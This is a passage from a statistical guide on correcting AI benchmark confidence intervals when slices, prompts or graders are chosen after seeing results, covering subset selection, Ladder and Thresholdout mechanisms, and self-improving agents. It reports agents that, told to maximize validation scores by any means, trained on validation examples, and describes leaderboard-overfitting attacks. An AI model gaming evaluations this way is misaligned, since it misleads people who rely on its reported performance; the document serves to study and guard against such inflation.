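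## Candidate sets fixed in advance but too large to list

A universal correction requires the developer to fix the candidate set before testing, but not to list every candidate. "Any selection of these 500 items", "any range of difficulty" and "any prompt text" each define a set in advance, though all three sets are far too large to list. Whether the corrected interval is still useful depends less on the number of candidates than on how freely the developer can pick out lucky answers.

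### Every subset of the items

Suppose a developer may report the model's average on any subset of a 500-item benchmark. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, so no program could score them all. But K depends only on the largest standardized error across subsets, which a program can find by sorting the items.

Treat the items as fixed, so that the target for a subset is the model's average chance of success on exactly those items. Let e(i) be the observed score on item i minus its true score. Assume that these errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A subset of m items then has the standardized error

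t = Σ e(i) / (σ√m)

For any given m, the largest t belongs to the subset with the m largest errors. The size of the subset involves a trade-off, because a few very lucky items have a high average error but also a large standard error, while a large subset dilutes the luck. If the developer keeps a share q of the N items, the cutoff lies z = Φ⁻¹(1 − q) standard deviations above zero, and the errors above it add up to about Nσφ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Dividing by σ√(qN) gives

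t ≈ √N × φ(z)/√q

The factor φ(z)/√q is largest when q is about 0.27, and its value there is 0.6363. K therefore grows as 0.6363√N.

Berk and colleagues derived this number for a regression with one predictor of interest and many control variables, each slightly correlated with that predictor. In this setting, leaving out a control adds its random error to the estimate. An analyst who wants an impressive coefficient therefore leaves out the 27% of controls whose errors move the estimate furthest in the desired direction.

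For 500 items, K is about 14, and the most misleading subset has about 135 items. If the model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly and answers each once, the standard error on 135 items is 4.3 points and the margin is about 61 points. That margin is useless, because no score can be more than 50 points from a true score of 50%. Averaging 16 independent runs per item divides the standard error by four and reduces the margin to about 15 points. The margin needs to be that wide because the luckiest 135 items would average about 65% over those 16 runs.

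These figures use only the leading term of K. The full 95% value for 500 items is between 15 and 16, which adds one or two points to the 15-point margin. Single runs also fit the bell curve poorly, because each answer is either right or wrong and its error can take only two values. With one run at 50% accuracy, the most misleading subset is the 250 or so items the model got right, and its standardized error is √250, or 15.8.

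A larger benchmark doesn't reduce the margin. K grows as √N while the standard error of a 27% subset shrinks as 1/√N, so with one run per item the margin is 61 points whether the benchmark has 500 items or 50,000. Only more runs per item reduce it, and a margin of 5 points would take about 150 runs per item.

### Between independent candidates and the Scheffé bound

Two reference values put the 14 in context. For k candidates with independent errors, K grows as √(2 ln k), which is 3.5 for k = 500. (The exact value is 3.9, since this too is only a leading term.) The upper reference is the Scheffé bound, from a classical method that covers every possible weighting of the data. A weighted average with weights w(i) has the standardized error

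t = Σ w(i)e(i) / (σ√Σw(i)²)

This is largest when the weights are proportional to the errors, and the maximum is √Σ(e(i)/σ)². Each squared term averages 1, so the maximum is about √N, or 22 for 500 items. The bound holds for any set of weighted averages of these items, even an infinite one.

K reaches only 64% of the Scheffé bound because someone who chooses a subset can give each item a weight of one or zero but can't give extra weight to the luckiest items. Berk and colleagues also derived a bound from the number of candidates alone. If there are a^N candidates, K is at most about √(1 − 1/a²) × √N. For subsets, a is 2, which gives 19. The Bonferroni formula would give 26, above the Scheffé bound, because it doesn't account for all 2⁵⁰⁰ scores coming from the same 500 errors.

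A developer can avoid most of this problem by committing in advance to keep nearly all the items. With 16 runs per item and at most 25 of the 500 items dropped, dropping items that scored low by chance can raise the score by only about 1.4 points, on top of the ordinary error in the full benchmark's score.

Extra runs help only when the claim is about the fixed items. For claims about new items, Li and Long (2026) prove in *The Price of Choosing Examples* that free choice of a subset leaves almost no useful interval. If a developer may report any k of n items, every valid correction based only on n, k and the confidence level must be at least 1 − 2k/n. With 500 items, that is at least 46 points for a subset of 135 and at least 80 points for a subset of 50. For the subset of 135, the proof uses a model with a true accuracy of 54%, which answers about 270 of the 500 items correctly. The developer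 can choose 135 of those and report a score of 100%.

### Slices defined by a rule

A developer who must choose slices by a stated rule about the items has much less freedom. Suppose experts rate the difficulty of 500 items before the test, and the developer may report the score on all items above any difficulty threshold. Although there are infinitely many thresholds, the slice changes only when the threshold passes an item, so at most 500 different slices are possible and K is at most 3.9. If the developer may choose any range between two thresholds, 500 × 501/2 = 125,250 slices are possible and the Bonferroni value of K is about 5.1.

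With one run per item at 50% accuracy, the margins on a 135-item slice are about 17 points for a single threshold and 22 points for a range, compared with 61 for free choice. Threshold and range margins also shrink on larger benchmarks. For thresholds, going from 500 to 5,000 items raises K only from 3.9 to 4.4, while the standard error of a slice with the same share of the items falls by two-thirds.

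Statisticians measure the flexibility of a set of rules by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of items that the rules can divide in every possible way. A single threshold has a VC dimension of 1, because it can never keep an easier item while dropping a harder one. Ranges have a dimension of 2: for three items in order of difficulty, no range contains the easiest and the hardest without the middle one. If the dimension is d, the rules can produce at most

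C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,d)

different slices of N items, where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. For ranges, this formula gives the 125,250 slices above plus the empty one. The total grows roughly as N to the power d, so K grows only as the square root of d ln N.

| What the developer may report from 500 items | Possible candidates | K |
|---|---|---|
| One slice chosen in advance | 1 | 1.96 |
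| Items above any difficulty threshold | 500 | 3.9 |
| Any range of difficulty | 125,250 | 5.1 |
| Any range of difficulty combined with any range of length | up to 2.6 billion | 6.7 |
| Any subset | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | about 14 |
| Any weighting of the items | infinite | about 22 |

The values for rules are upper limits that ignore the overlap between slices. For thresholds on 500 items, a bootstrap that accounts for this overlap would give a K of about 3 instead of 3.9.

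The developer has to fix both the features and the type of rule in advance. Forty features with a free choice of range on each give about five million slices and a K of 5.7, a modest increase. But no feature may depend on the tested model's answers, because a threshold on how often the model failed each item would let the developer choose slices almost as freely as in the all-subsets case.

### Fairness audits over infinitely many groups

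People who audit algorithms for fairness need the same kind of guarantee, because they check whether a system works badly for any group defined by age, sex, race or a combination of these. Cherian and Candès prove that their bootstrap can give lower limits that hold for all groups at once, even if there are infinitely many. For a benchmark, the groups are slices, and each limit applies to new items that satisfy the slice's rule.

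Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The items are independent draws from one population, and nobody used them to train the model.
- Each item's score lies within fixed limits, as it does for scores between 0 and 1.
- The collection of groups has a finite VC dimension. Ranges, rectangles and most other rules that people can easily interpret qualify, but "every subset" does not.
- The scores vary within at least one group.

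The guarantee is asymptotic. As the number of items grows, the chance that every limit is correct approaches 95%, rather than staying above it as with Bonferroni.

Cherian and Candès audited a method that predicts a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Using 4,000 test cases with inputs between 0 and 5, they computed limits on the method's success rate in 1,275 intervals of the input. With 95% confidence, the success rate was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2. They restricted the audit to 1,275 intervals to save computing time, not because the theorem required it.

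The theorem gives tiny groups little weight so that they don't dominate the calculation. In the basic version, a group's margin is proportional to 1/share², where the share is the fraction of all items that are in the group. Halving a group quadruples its margin but raises its standard error by only 41%. The resulting limits were useful only for the largest groups.

The improved version restores the usual 1/√share scaling for groups above a minimum size and keeps the steeper rule below it. The demonstration used a minimum of 1% of the data, which would be 50 of the 5,000 items in the running example. Every 100-item slice would then get a normal margin, while a slice of 25 items would get four times the margin of a slice of 50. However, the largest groups get somewhat wider margins than in the basic version.

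The large-sample condition matters for benchmarks. In Cherian and Candès's simulations, all the limits together should have been correct 90% of the time. The improved version achieved only 81% to 87% with 100 to 400 test cases, and 88% and 91% in the two settings tested with 1,600 cases. Exact binomial limits are therefore the safer choice for a benchmark of a few hundred right-or-wrong items.

An auditor may need only to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model scores above 60% on a slice. Cherian and Candès give a separate test for this. It uses a simple sum over the items in each slice, so a computer can find the most extreme range without trying every range. The auditor learns less from this test than from an interval, and the test is weak for small slices.

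### Every possible prompt text

Prompts don't have a small VC dimension to rely on, and their number is unlimited because a prompt can be any text. But the Bonferroni correction can divide the error allowance α unequally among the candidates, as long as the shares add up to no more than α.

Suppose that before testing, the developer assigns every possible text s a probability P(s), with the probabilities adding up to at most one. Text s then gets the allowance αP(s), so likely prompts receive a reasonable share and bizarre ones receive a tiny but nonzero share. A language model can supply the probabilities. It assigns each token (a word or part of a word) a probability given the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. The product must include the probability that the text ends where it does, because otherwise the total over texts of all lengths would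 exceed one.

The allowances become so small that the bell curve is no longer a safe approximation. Hoeffding's inequality avoids it. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the average misses the true score by more than r with a probability of at most 2exp(−2nr²). Setting this equal to αP(s) and solving for r gives the margin:

r(s) = √{[ln(1/P(s)) + ln(2/α)] / (2n)}

The term ln(1/P(s)) is the surprisal of the text, measured in nats. Each additional nat makes the text less probable by a factor of e, about 2.7. If each token in a 20-token prompt has a probability of about one in 20, it adds 3 nats, so the whole prompt has a surprisal of 60 nats. This is like choosing from a list of about 10²⁶ equally likely prompts.

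| Prompt on 1,000 items | Cost in nats | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt chosen in advance | 0 | 4.3 points |
| Any of 100 listed prompts | 4.6 | 6.4 points |
| 20 tokens at 3 nats each | 60 | 17.8 points |
| 20 tokens, all 50,000 vocabulary tokens equally likely | 216 | 33.2 points |

An 18-point margin is wide, but it applies to whichever text the developer chose. An auditor can compute it without the list of rejected prompts, using only the winning text, its score, the number of items and the language model that the developer named before testing. The same formula covers a prompt that someone wrote after seeing earlier results, because that text already had its share of the 5%. It doesn't cover a choice among slices, models or graders, which would each need a share too.

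The margin narrows slowly with more items. Reducing the 20-token prompt's margin to 4.3 points would take about 17,000 items. For scores near 0% or 100%, exact binomial limits with the same allowance are much tighter than Hoeffding's. If the prompt scored 95% on 1,000 items, the exact lower limit would be about 84%, compared with 77% using Hoeffding's.

### Testing the method on image classifiers

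In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used this kind of weighting to explain why heavily tuned prompts often work on new data. They studied CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. A CLIP classifier has one short text for each class, such as "This is a dog", and picks the class whose text best fits the image. The researchers took each text's probability from LLaMA-7B, a language model that had no part in the search.

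To simulate an overeager prompt engineer, they built each text one token at a time, trying all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary at each step and keeping whichever most improved accuracy on the training images. They also tested prompts that other researchers had written by hand. They compared limits based on the language model with limits that treated all texts of the same length as equally likely.

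| Classifier | Error on images used for tuning | Error on new images | Upper limit, equal weights | Upper limit, language-model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, searched | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100, searched | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome, searched | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet, handwritten | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

The language model's weights removed more than half of the extra margin in every row. The limits were still well above the real error, because they also have to cover texts that would have overfitted badly. Akinwande and colleagues also gave some training images random labels. Accuracy on the training images fell along with accuracy on new ones, so the search could not find prompts that fitted the false labels. This suggests short prompts have little capacity to memorize a test, at least for CLIP.

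These results relied on large training sets. With 20 images per class, the limit for CIFAR-10 was 63.4%, while the actual error was 13.8%. Equal weights gave a limit of 167.5%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%. The guarantee also assumes that CLIP's developers did not train it on the images used for tuning. Akinwande and colleagues could not check this because the training data are not public. Language-model benchmarks have the same problem whenever test questions may have leaked into the training data.

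### Making good prompts cheaper

The choice of probabilities affects the interval's width but not its validity, so a developer can base them on a guess about which kinds of text will win. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, did this by giving the language model an introduction before it assigned probabilities. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech, with at most a few hundred labelled comments.

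The handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" had a negative log-probability of 39.6 nats with no introduction. Adding a short introduction to indicate that a prompt for hate-speech detection would follow reduced this to 26.9 nats. On 1,000 items, that reduction would cut the margin from 14.7 to 12.4 percentage points.

Madras and colleagues then ran two automated prompt searches. The one that optimized only for accuracy chose a 30-word question that listed race, religion and other characteristics and had a penalty of 83.3 nats. The one that minimized the upper limit on the error chose "Is this hate speech?", which had a penalty of 17.4 nats. On 1,000 items, their margins would be 20.9 and 10.3 points, respectively.

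The shorter prompt also had the lower error on new comments, 11.2% compared with 14.1%, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The guaranteed upper limit on its error was 46.8%, with 90% confidence. This limit is far too high to describe the prompt's real performance, but the longer prompt's limit was 163%.

The researchers also optimized the introduction, using prompts that had done well in an earlier search. This gave the lowest error on new comments, 10.4%, but a higher upper limit of 69.5%. Items used to optimize the introduction also can't count toward the score that the interval covers. A developer who writes the introduction from general knowledge of the task can count every item.

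### Long prompts

A long prompt can make the correction useless. At 3 nats per token, a 400-token prompt comes to 1,200 nats, which gives a margin of 78 points on 1,000 items. Developers often write instructions this long, and worked examples make them longer.

Some of this width is unavoidable without further assumptions about the model. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that performance on a test can fail to carry over to new items once the prompt's length is comparable to the number of items. For a vocabulary of T tokens and any ε between 0 and 1, they show that if the length L satisfies

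L ≥ N(2 − ln ε)/ln T

there is a language model and a population of items for which some prompt of length L has a gap of at least 1 − ε between its test score and its true score. This happens with probability of at least 1 − ε. With 1,000 items, 50,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, the required length is about 400 tokens. The proof gives every possible test its own prompt and constructs a model that answers correctly only on the test that matches the prompt.

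No one would build such a model, and the random-label experiment with CLIP suggests that real models behave much better with short prompts. But the theorem rules out a narrow interval that holds for every model and every 400-token prompt on 1,000 items. Yu and colleagues also give an upper limit on the gap for all prompts up to a given length. This limit shrinks when the number of items grows faster than the prompt length, but its constants are so large that it exceeds 100 points for 20-token prompts and 1,000 items. The simple calculation with equally likely tokens gives 33 points.

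### How much wider than necessary?

Li and Long compared such limits with the actual exaggeration in scores. They combined four instruction templates, four ways of retrieving examples and four layouts into 64 prompt recipes, and tested them on sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. The selection term for 64 recipes is ln 64, or 4.16 nats, so the one-sided 95% margin on 64 questions is 23.6 points.

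In 24,000 simulated selections with two models, the exaggeration never exceeded the 95% margin. Choosing the best of all 64 recipes on 64 questions produced an average exaggeration of 2.3 points for one model and 2.8 for the other. The 95th percentiles were 7.1 and 7.4 points, less than a third of the margin. The recipes ran on the same questions and made many of the same mistakes, and some were clearly worse than others. A formula based only on probabilities doesn't account for either fact, so the bootstrap is the better choice for a set this small.

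Li and Long also show how to reduce the penalty for selection when several prompts are about equally good. Instead of always using the winner, their method picks a prompt at random for each new question, favoring prompts with fewer errors. The penalty then depends on how far the selection probabilities are from those fixed before testing. It fell from 4.16 nats to between 0.86 and 1.78, and the error on new questions stayed within one percentage point of the winner's. With 64 questions, the upper limit on one model's error fell from 32.4% to 29.2%. That limit applies to the random mixture, so a developer couldn't use it to advertise a single prompt.

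Cutting the 64 prompts to the best eight by their test scores doesn't reduce the correction needed. Correcting only for the choice among eight covers ln 8 of the original ln 64 nats and omits the other ln 8 for reaching the shortlist.

Unequal allowances also help when the list is short enough to write out. In the running example, splitting the 5% equally among the whole suite and the 50 slices gives each of the 51 candidates a K of 3.3 and the suite score a margin of 2.3 points. If the developer instead reserves half of the 5% for the suite before testing, the suite's K falls to 2.24 and its margin to 1.6 points. The slices share the other half, which raises their K only to 3.48.

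## Slices and prompts invented after seeing results

Developers often run a prompt, look at its score, write a better one and repeat, and few assign a share of the error allowance to every possible prompt before they test. This process adds candidates in response to the data, so the multiplier K for a fixed list no longer applies.

### Why counting the prompts tried is not enough

The theorem of Kuchibhotla and colleagues covers any choice from a set that the analyst fixed before examining the data. K describes the largest error within that set. If the set depends on the results, a different draw of items would produce a different list of prompts, so there is no single set of errors for K to describe. Putting 20 into the Šidák formula after a 20-round search does not solve this, because 20 counts only the prompts tried in that search, which were chosen partly on the basis of the results.

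Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the model guesses independently under every prompt, so its true score is always 50%. A searcher runs 19 prompts and learns only whether each one scored above or below 50%. The twentieth candidate is a small program that reverses the answers from every prompt that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 19 sets. The program's true score is still 50%, but it scores 54.4% on average on the 1,000 test questions, because each set of answers, after any reversal, tends to be right on slightly more than half of them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards.

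For 20 candidates fixed in advance, a margin of 5.8 points is wide enough in at least 95% of evaluations, but here it misses the program's true score about 13% of the time. The count of 20 is too low because the last candidate was chosen from 2¹⁹ (524,288) possible votes using the test results, which inflated its score. If the searcher runs 199 prompts before the vote, the program scores about 64%, while the margin for 200 fixed candidates is only 6.7 points.

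### Counting every prompt the search could have reached

The analyst can restore a valid interval by counting all the prompts that any results could have led to. These prompts form a tree. The first prompt is the root. If the searcher can receive b different replies after each round, there are b possible second prompts, b² possible third prompts and b¹⁹ possible twentieth prompts. The total is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b¹⁹

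Each prompt in the tree is fixed before the test, because it depends only on the searcher's habits and on one particular sequence of replies. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each of them, and dividing the error allowance among all N gives the margin for n items:

r = √{ln(2N/α) / (2n)}

| What the searcher learns after each of 20 rounds on 1,000 items | Possible prompts | 95% margin |
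|---|---|---|
| Anything, but all 20 prompts were fixed beforehand | 20 | 5.8 points |
| "Better" or "not better" | about 1 million | 9.4 points |
| The score to the nearest whole percent | about 10³⁸ | 21 points |
| The exact score | about 10⁵⁷ | 26 points |
| Which items were right and wrong | about 10⁵⁷²⁰ | more than 100 points |

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove the general version in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If the earlier steps of an analysis can have at most M different outputs, and the next step goes wrong with probability at most β for each fixed output, then it goes wrong with probability at most M × β overall. Using this bound doesn't require drawing the tree or predicting what the searcher would have tried. The searcher can be a program, a language model or an engineer, as long as information about the test items reaches it only through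 the counted replies. An engineer who looks at three failed questions between rounds breaks this condition, even if the official feedback was one word.

The 9.4-point margin also assumes that the developer set a limit of 20 rounds beforehand. A developer who wants the option to continue can allot α/(t(t + 1)) to round t, since these shares never total more than α, however long the search lasts. The margin in round 20 is then 10.7 points.

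When the searcher sees exact scores, the tree often doesn't give the smallest correction. The probability-weighted method gives a 20-token prompt a margin of about 18 points on 1,000 items, regardless of what the searcher saw, provided the developer named the language model that assigns the probabilities before testing began.

### When the searcher reads individual results

Item-level feedback quickly makes the count useless. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to get 1,000 items right or wrong, so one look at the item results raises the margin for the next prompt to 59 points, and three looks raise it above 100. Transcripts contain even more information because they also show how the model failed.

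Slice scores have a similar effect. In the running example, a developer who sees only the exact suite score after each of 20 rounds needs a margin of about 13 points for the 5,000-item suite. If the developer also sees all 50 slice scores each time, the margin rises to 66 points.

These margins are limits on what any searcher could achieve, including one who tries to cheat. With the item results and the questions, a searcher could write the correct answers into the prompt and score 100%. The margins don't estimate how far off an ordinary developer's score is. If 20 prompts all have a true score of 60% and independent errors, and the feedback doesn't help the searcher, the highest score on 1,000 items will be about 2.9 points too high on average. The error for a developer who revises prompts in good faith should usually be much closer to this figure than to 26 points, but the counting argument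 doesn't guarantee this.

### The Ladder

Since the margin depends on how much the replies reveal, an organization that runs a benchmark can protect it by revealing less. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which entrants submit repeatedly and see their score on hidden data each time. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set step:

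```
best = none
for each new submission:
    score = its average on the hidden items
    if best is none, or score > best + step:
        best = score, rounded to the nearest multiple of step
    report best
```

An entrant whose submission is worse or only slightly better sees the same number as before. With a step of 5 points, the reported score can rise at most 20 times after the first release, so there are far fewer possible sequences of replies. By the tree count, the margin needed on 1,000 items is then about 12 points instead of 26 after 20 rounds, and 19 instead of 83 after 200. The drawback is that the reported score never shows the entrant a real improvement of 3 points.

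Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that chooses its own step size. It releases a new score when the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They simulated their voting attack on 4,000 hidden labels. Under the usual rules of Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, the reported score moved further from the true score with every submission, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The original leaderboard had shown little overfitting, and the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten.

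The protection weakens if one person can run several searches. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company with ten teams tuning prompts on one benchmark is similar to a participant with several accounts if the teams share what they learn.

It also weakens when there are several ways to be best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks that report scores on several tasks. With a fixed number of tasks, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks reaches a large enough multiple of that logarithm, the number needed can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, which is as bad as answering every question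 a searcher might ask.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 random ways of dividing the questions between two models. When the attacker was shown an overall score only if it set a new record, its final system ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. This rose to 95% when the attacker was shown the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. No ordinary developer submits 32,768 entries, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this weakness affects normal development.

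### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues limit feedback differently. The developer gives the searcher a set of practice items to study freely and keeps a holdout set hidden. For each new prompt, their Thresholdout algorithm compares the scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as one point plus a little random noise, the algorithm returns the practice score, so the searcher learns only that the two scores are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. The algorithm stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

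In theory, a searcher who rarely overfits the practice items can therefore ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the failures stay within the budget.

However, the constants in the proof are too large for most benchmarks. For 20 prompts, a budget of one failure, and an error of at most 10 points with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.1 million holdout items. The algorithm may work well with far fewer, but a developer with 1,000 items can't use the theorem to justify an interval. Directly counting replies gives much better guarantees at that size.

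### Error budgets for self-improving agents

Automated agents now modify their own prompts, tools and code, and keep whatever scores better on a fixed test. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the tree count to this process in a method called REUSE. In each round it compares up to K new versions with the current one (here K is a number of versions, not the multiplier), and the agent learns only which version, if any, it promoted. A comparison in round t, after p earlier promotions, receives the error allowance

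δ = α × w(t) × v(p) / [C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where w(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v(p) = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). The term C(t − 1, p) × K^p is the number of possible histories with p promotions, and the extra K allows for the choice among versions in the current round. With eight versions per round and α = 0.05, the first comparisons get an allowance of about 0.0016 each. By round 100, after three promotions, the allowance is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The method therefore accepts large early gains fairly easily and demands overwhelming evidence later.

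Sun and colleagues tried it on predicting forest cover, where a small language model proposed changes to a prediction program over 200 rounds. They repeated the search 30 times and checked every promotion on 50,000 separate examples.

| Rule, with 2,000 reused test items | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of each round if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
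| Bonferroni for 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

Nearly a fifth of the promotions under the simplest rule made the program no better. Yet the final program was as good as the one REUSE produced, and the reused items overstated its total improvement by only 0.43 points. False promotions matter a lot to someone who wants to certify each step, but they hardly affected the end result in this experiment. The Bonferroni rule also made no false promotions, although its guarantee doesn't cover an adaptive search. It did worse because it was as strict in the first round as in the last.

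### How much adaptive searches overfit in practice

The first reassuring evidence came from competitions and image benchmarks. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the public leaderboards of more than 100 Kaggle competitions with final rankings on separate data and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Other researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new images, but models that had improved on the old test had mostly improved on the new one too.

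Blum and Hardt suggest that people who react only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues propose that successful strategies are short. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the final method is often a handful of familiar choices, which can't carry much information about individual test items.

They tested this with agents based on Claude Opus, which trained models on eight datasets. When the agents saw only validation scores, performance on held-out data followed those scores closely throughout the search. A second agent, which received a description of at most 32 tokens and no validation data, matched the first to within a 5% shortfall at 38 of 41 improvements. Replacing the scores with "improved" or "not improved" didn't make the agents worse. With 50 rounds, at most seven improvements and 5,000 items, the tree count gives margins of 2.4 to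 4.7 points. On the five classification datasets, which had 5,000 to 50,000 validation items, a tighter binomial version of the count gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The real gaps were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

Bertran and colleagues then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Some agents had trained on the validation examples. The type of access and the instructions affected the gap between validation and held-out results more than the number of rounds did.

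Prompt optimizers often work under worse conditions than those agents did, because they use few items and read the failures. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models over at most three rounds, using feedback that included the questions and answers from validation items. Across the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 points on held-out ones. On a legal task with 25 validation items, one model gained 12 points on those items but lost 2 on held-out ones, while the other gained 20 and 2. In a separate check, accuracy on the test items was 95.3% when the optimizer's feedback also included those items, and 73.4% when it didn't.

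Part of the 2.7-point average gap is the ordinary winner's curse, since the method returns the prompt with the best validation score. The 14 to 32 validation items per run are too few to separate that from adaptive overfitting. Other results have the same ambiguity. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right, then differed by 8.3 points on 120 new ones. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose its prompts using 24 tasks. The average reward on 500 tasks about other topics rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a real gain but smaller than the gain on the original 24. The paper attributes the difference to selecting prompts on a small sample with a noisy grader, not to memorized answers.

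The tree count can help with some optimizers but not others. The optimizer in *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) makes 24 revisions and keeps each one only if it beats the previous validation score on 100 items. If the optimizer learns only whether each revision was kept, the margin is 32 points, and it would be 10 points with 1,000 items. The agent in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) instead keeps notes on which examples each prompt change helped or hurt. If those notes cover the items used for the reported score, the tree count gives no useful limit. On 150 test questions, a prompt that this agent preferred without validating scored 52.0%, and the prompt with the best validation score got 49.3%. The difference is four questions, which is too few to show that the agent's judgment was better than the validation scores.

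Adaptive search seems to add little to the usual winner's curse when a developer has thousands of items and sees only overall scores. The evidence is much less reassuring for developers who search by reading individual failures on a few dozen items.

### Slices found by software

Slice-discovery tools look for groups of items on which a model does unusually well or badly. Developers use them to find weaknesses, but can also use them to find a strength to advertise. How much correction such a slice needs depends on the information the tool used to form the groups.

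Some tools search combinations of recorded features, such as subject, language and length. If the benchmark has 40 yes-or-no tags and the tool searches combinations of up to three, there are 82,240 possible slices, and the Bonferroni value of K is 5.0. The interval is valid even if the developer ran the tool after seeing the results, provided the tags and the limit of three were already in place and whoever assigned the tags did not use the model's answers.

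Other tools cluster items by similarity. If the clusters depend only on the wording of the questions, and the developer fixed the settings in advance, each cluster is an ordinary slice and the analyst corrects for the number of clusters. If the tool also uses the model's errors to form the clusters, it can group almost any set of items that the model got right by luck. The analyst then has to correct as if the developer could have picked any subset of items, which leaves no useful interval for new items.

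A language model can also read the results and describe what the successes or failures have in common. For example, *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) tells its prompt-writing agent to sort all failures by type of reasoning error before it writes a new prompt. These categories help repair a prompt, but they aren't slices whose accuracy can be measured, because they contain only failures.

To turn a description into a slice, someone has to sort all the items by it, both those the model got right and those it got wrong, without seeing the model's answers. This works for "problems that require converting units", which a reader can judge from the question alone, but not for "problems where the model lost track of the units", which a reader can judge only from the answers.

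A description that passes can have a valid interval, but the interval is often very wide. Suppose that before testing, the developer named one language model to assign probabilities to descriptions and another to sort the items. A ten-token description at 3 nats per token has a surprisal of 30 nats, which gives a margin of 41 points on a slice of 100 items and 13 points on a slice of 1,000. In the running example, a 100-item strength that a language model found after the test would need a margin almost three times as wide as one of the 50 original slices. If the developer skipped this preparation, the description is still a reasonable hypothesis to test on new items.

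### Which late changes a broader set can cover

The tree requires a record of all the feedback, which many developers don't have. Developers without that record can use a broader candidate set instead, as long as the set already contained the later-invented prompt or slice before the test began.

| Change after seeing results | Set that would cover it | Cost of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Combining two of the 50 subjects | All 50 subjects and 1,225 pairs | K = 4.1 |
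| Defining a slice by up to three of 40 tags | All 82,240 combinations | K = 5.0 |
| Choosing a range of difficulty in a 5,000-item suite | Every range | K = 5.9 |
| Rewriting the prompt | All texts, weighted by a language model | 18 points for 20 tokens on 1,000 items |
| Describing a slice in words | All descriptions, weighted in the same way | 41 points for ten tokens on 100 items |
| Dropping individual items | Every subset | No useful interval for new items |

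An analyst who picks the broader set after seeing the results is still selecting based on those results, because some neatly defined set of slices will always contain the winner, and a different winner might have led the analyst to a different set. The choice is more credible if it follows a document that predates the test, such as the tags published with the benchmark or a tool's default settings. Without such a document, a very broad set is still a better basis than a narrow one, but the 95% confidence level is no longer guaranteed.

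Correcting for a set of slices and prompts, however large, does not account for new items that the developer adds because the first score was disappointing. The decision to continue then depends on the results so far. If someone computes the ordinary 95% interval after each of five equal batches, at least one of the five intervals excludes the true score in about 14% of evaluations. A developer who fixed the batches in advance could correct for five looks, but one who kept adding items until the score looked good has no fixed number of looks to correct for.

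A new grader changes what counts as a correct answer, so it also changes the true score. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found a difference between two safety graders so large that no interval for sampling error would cover it. If the developer listed several graders before the test, each one adds candidates in the usual way. The problem is much worse if someone wrote the grader after reading the transcripts, because its rules can accept exactly the answers this model happened to give.

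New metrics change the true score as well. Suppose a model has an independent 60% chance of solving each item on every attempt. If the developer switches from "solved on the first attempt" to "solved at least once in five attempts", the true score rises from 60% to 99%. The increase comes from the new metric, not luck, and a wider interval around 99% would still exclude 60%. The developer can publish the 99% alongside the score on the original metric, as an accurate answer to a different question.

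## Checking the chosen prompt or slice on fresh items

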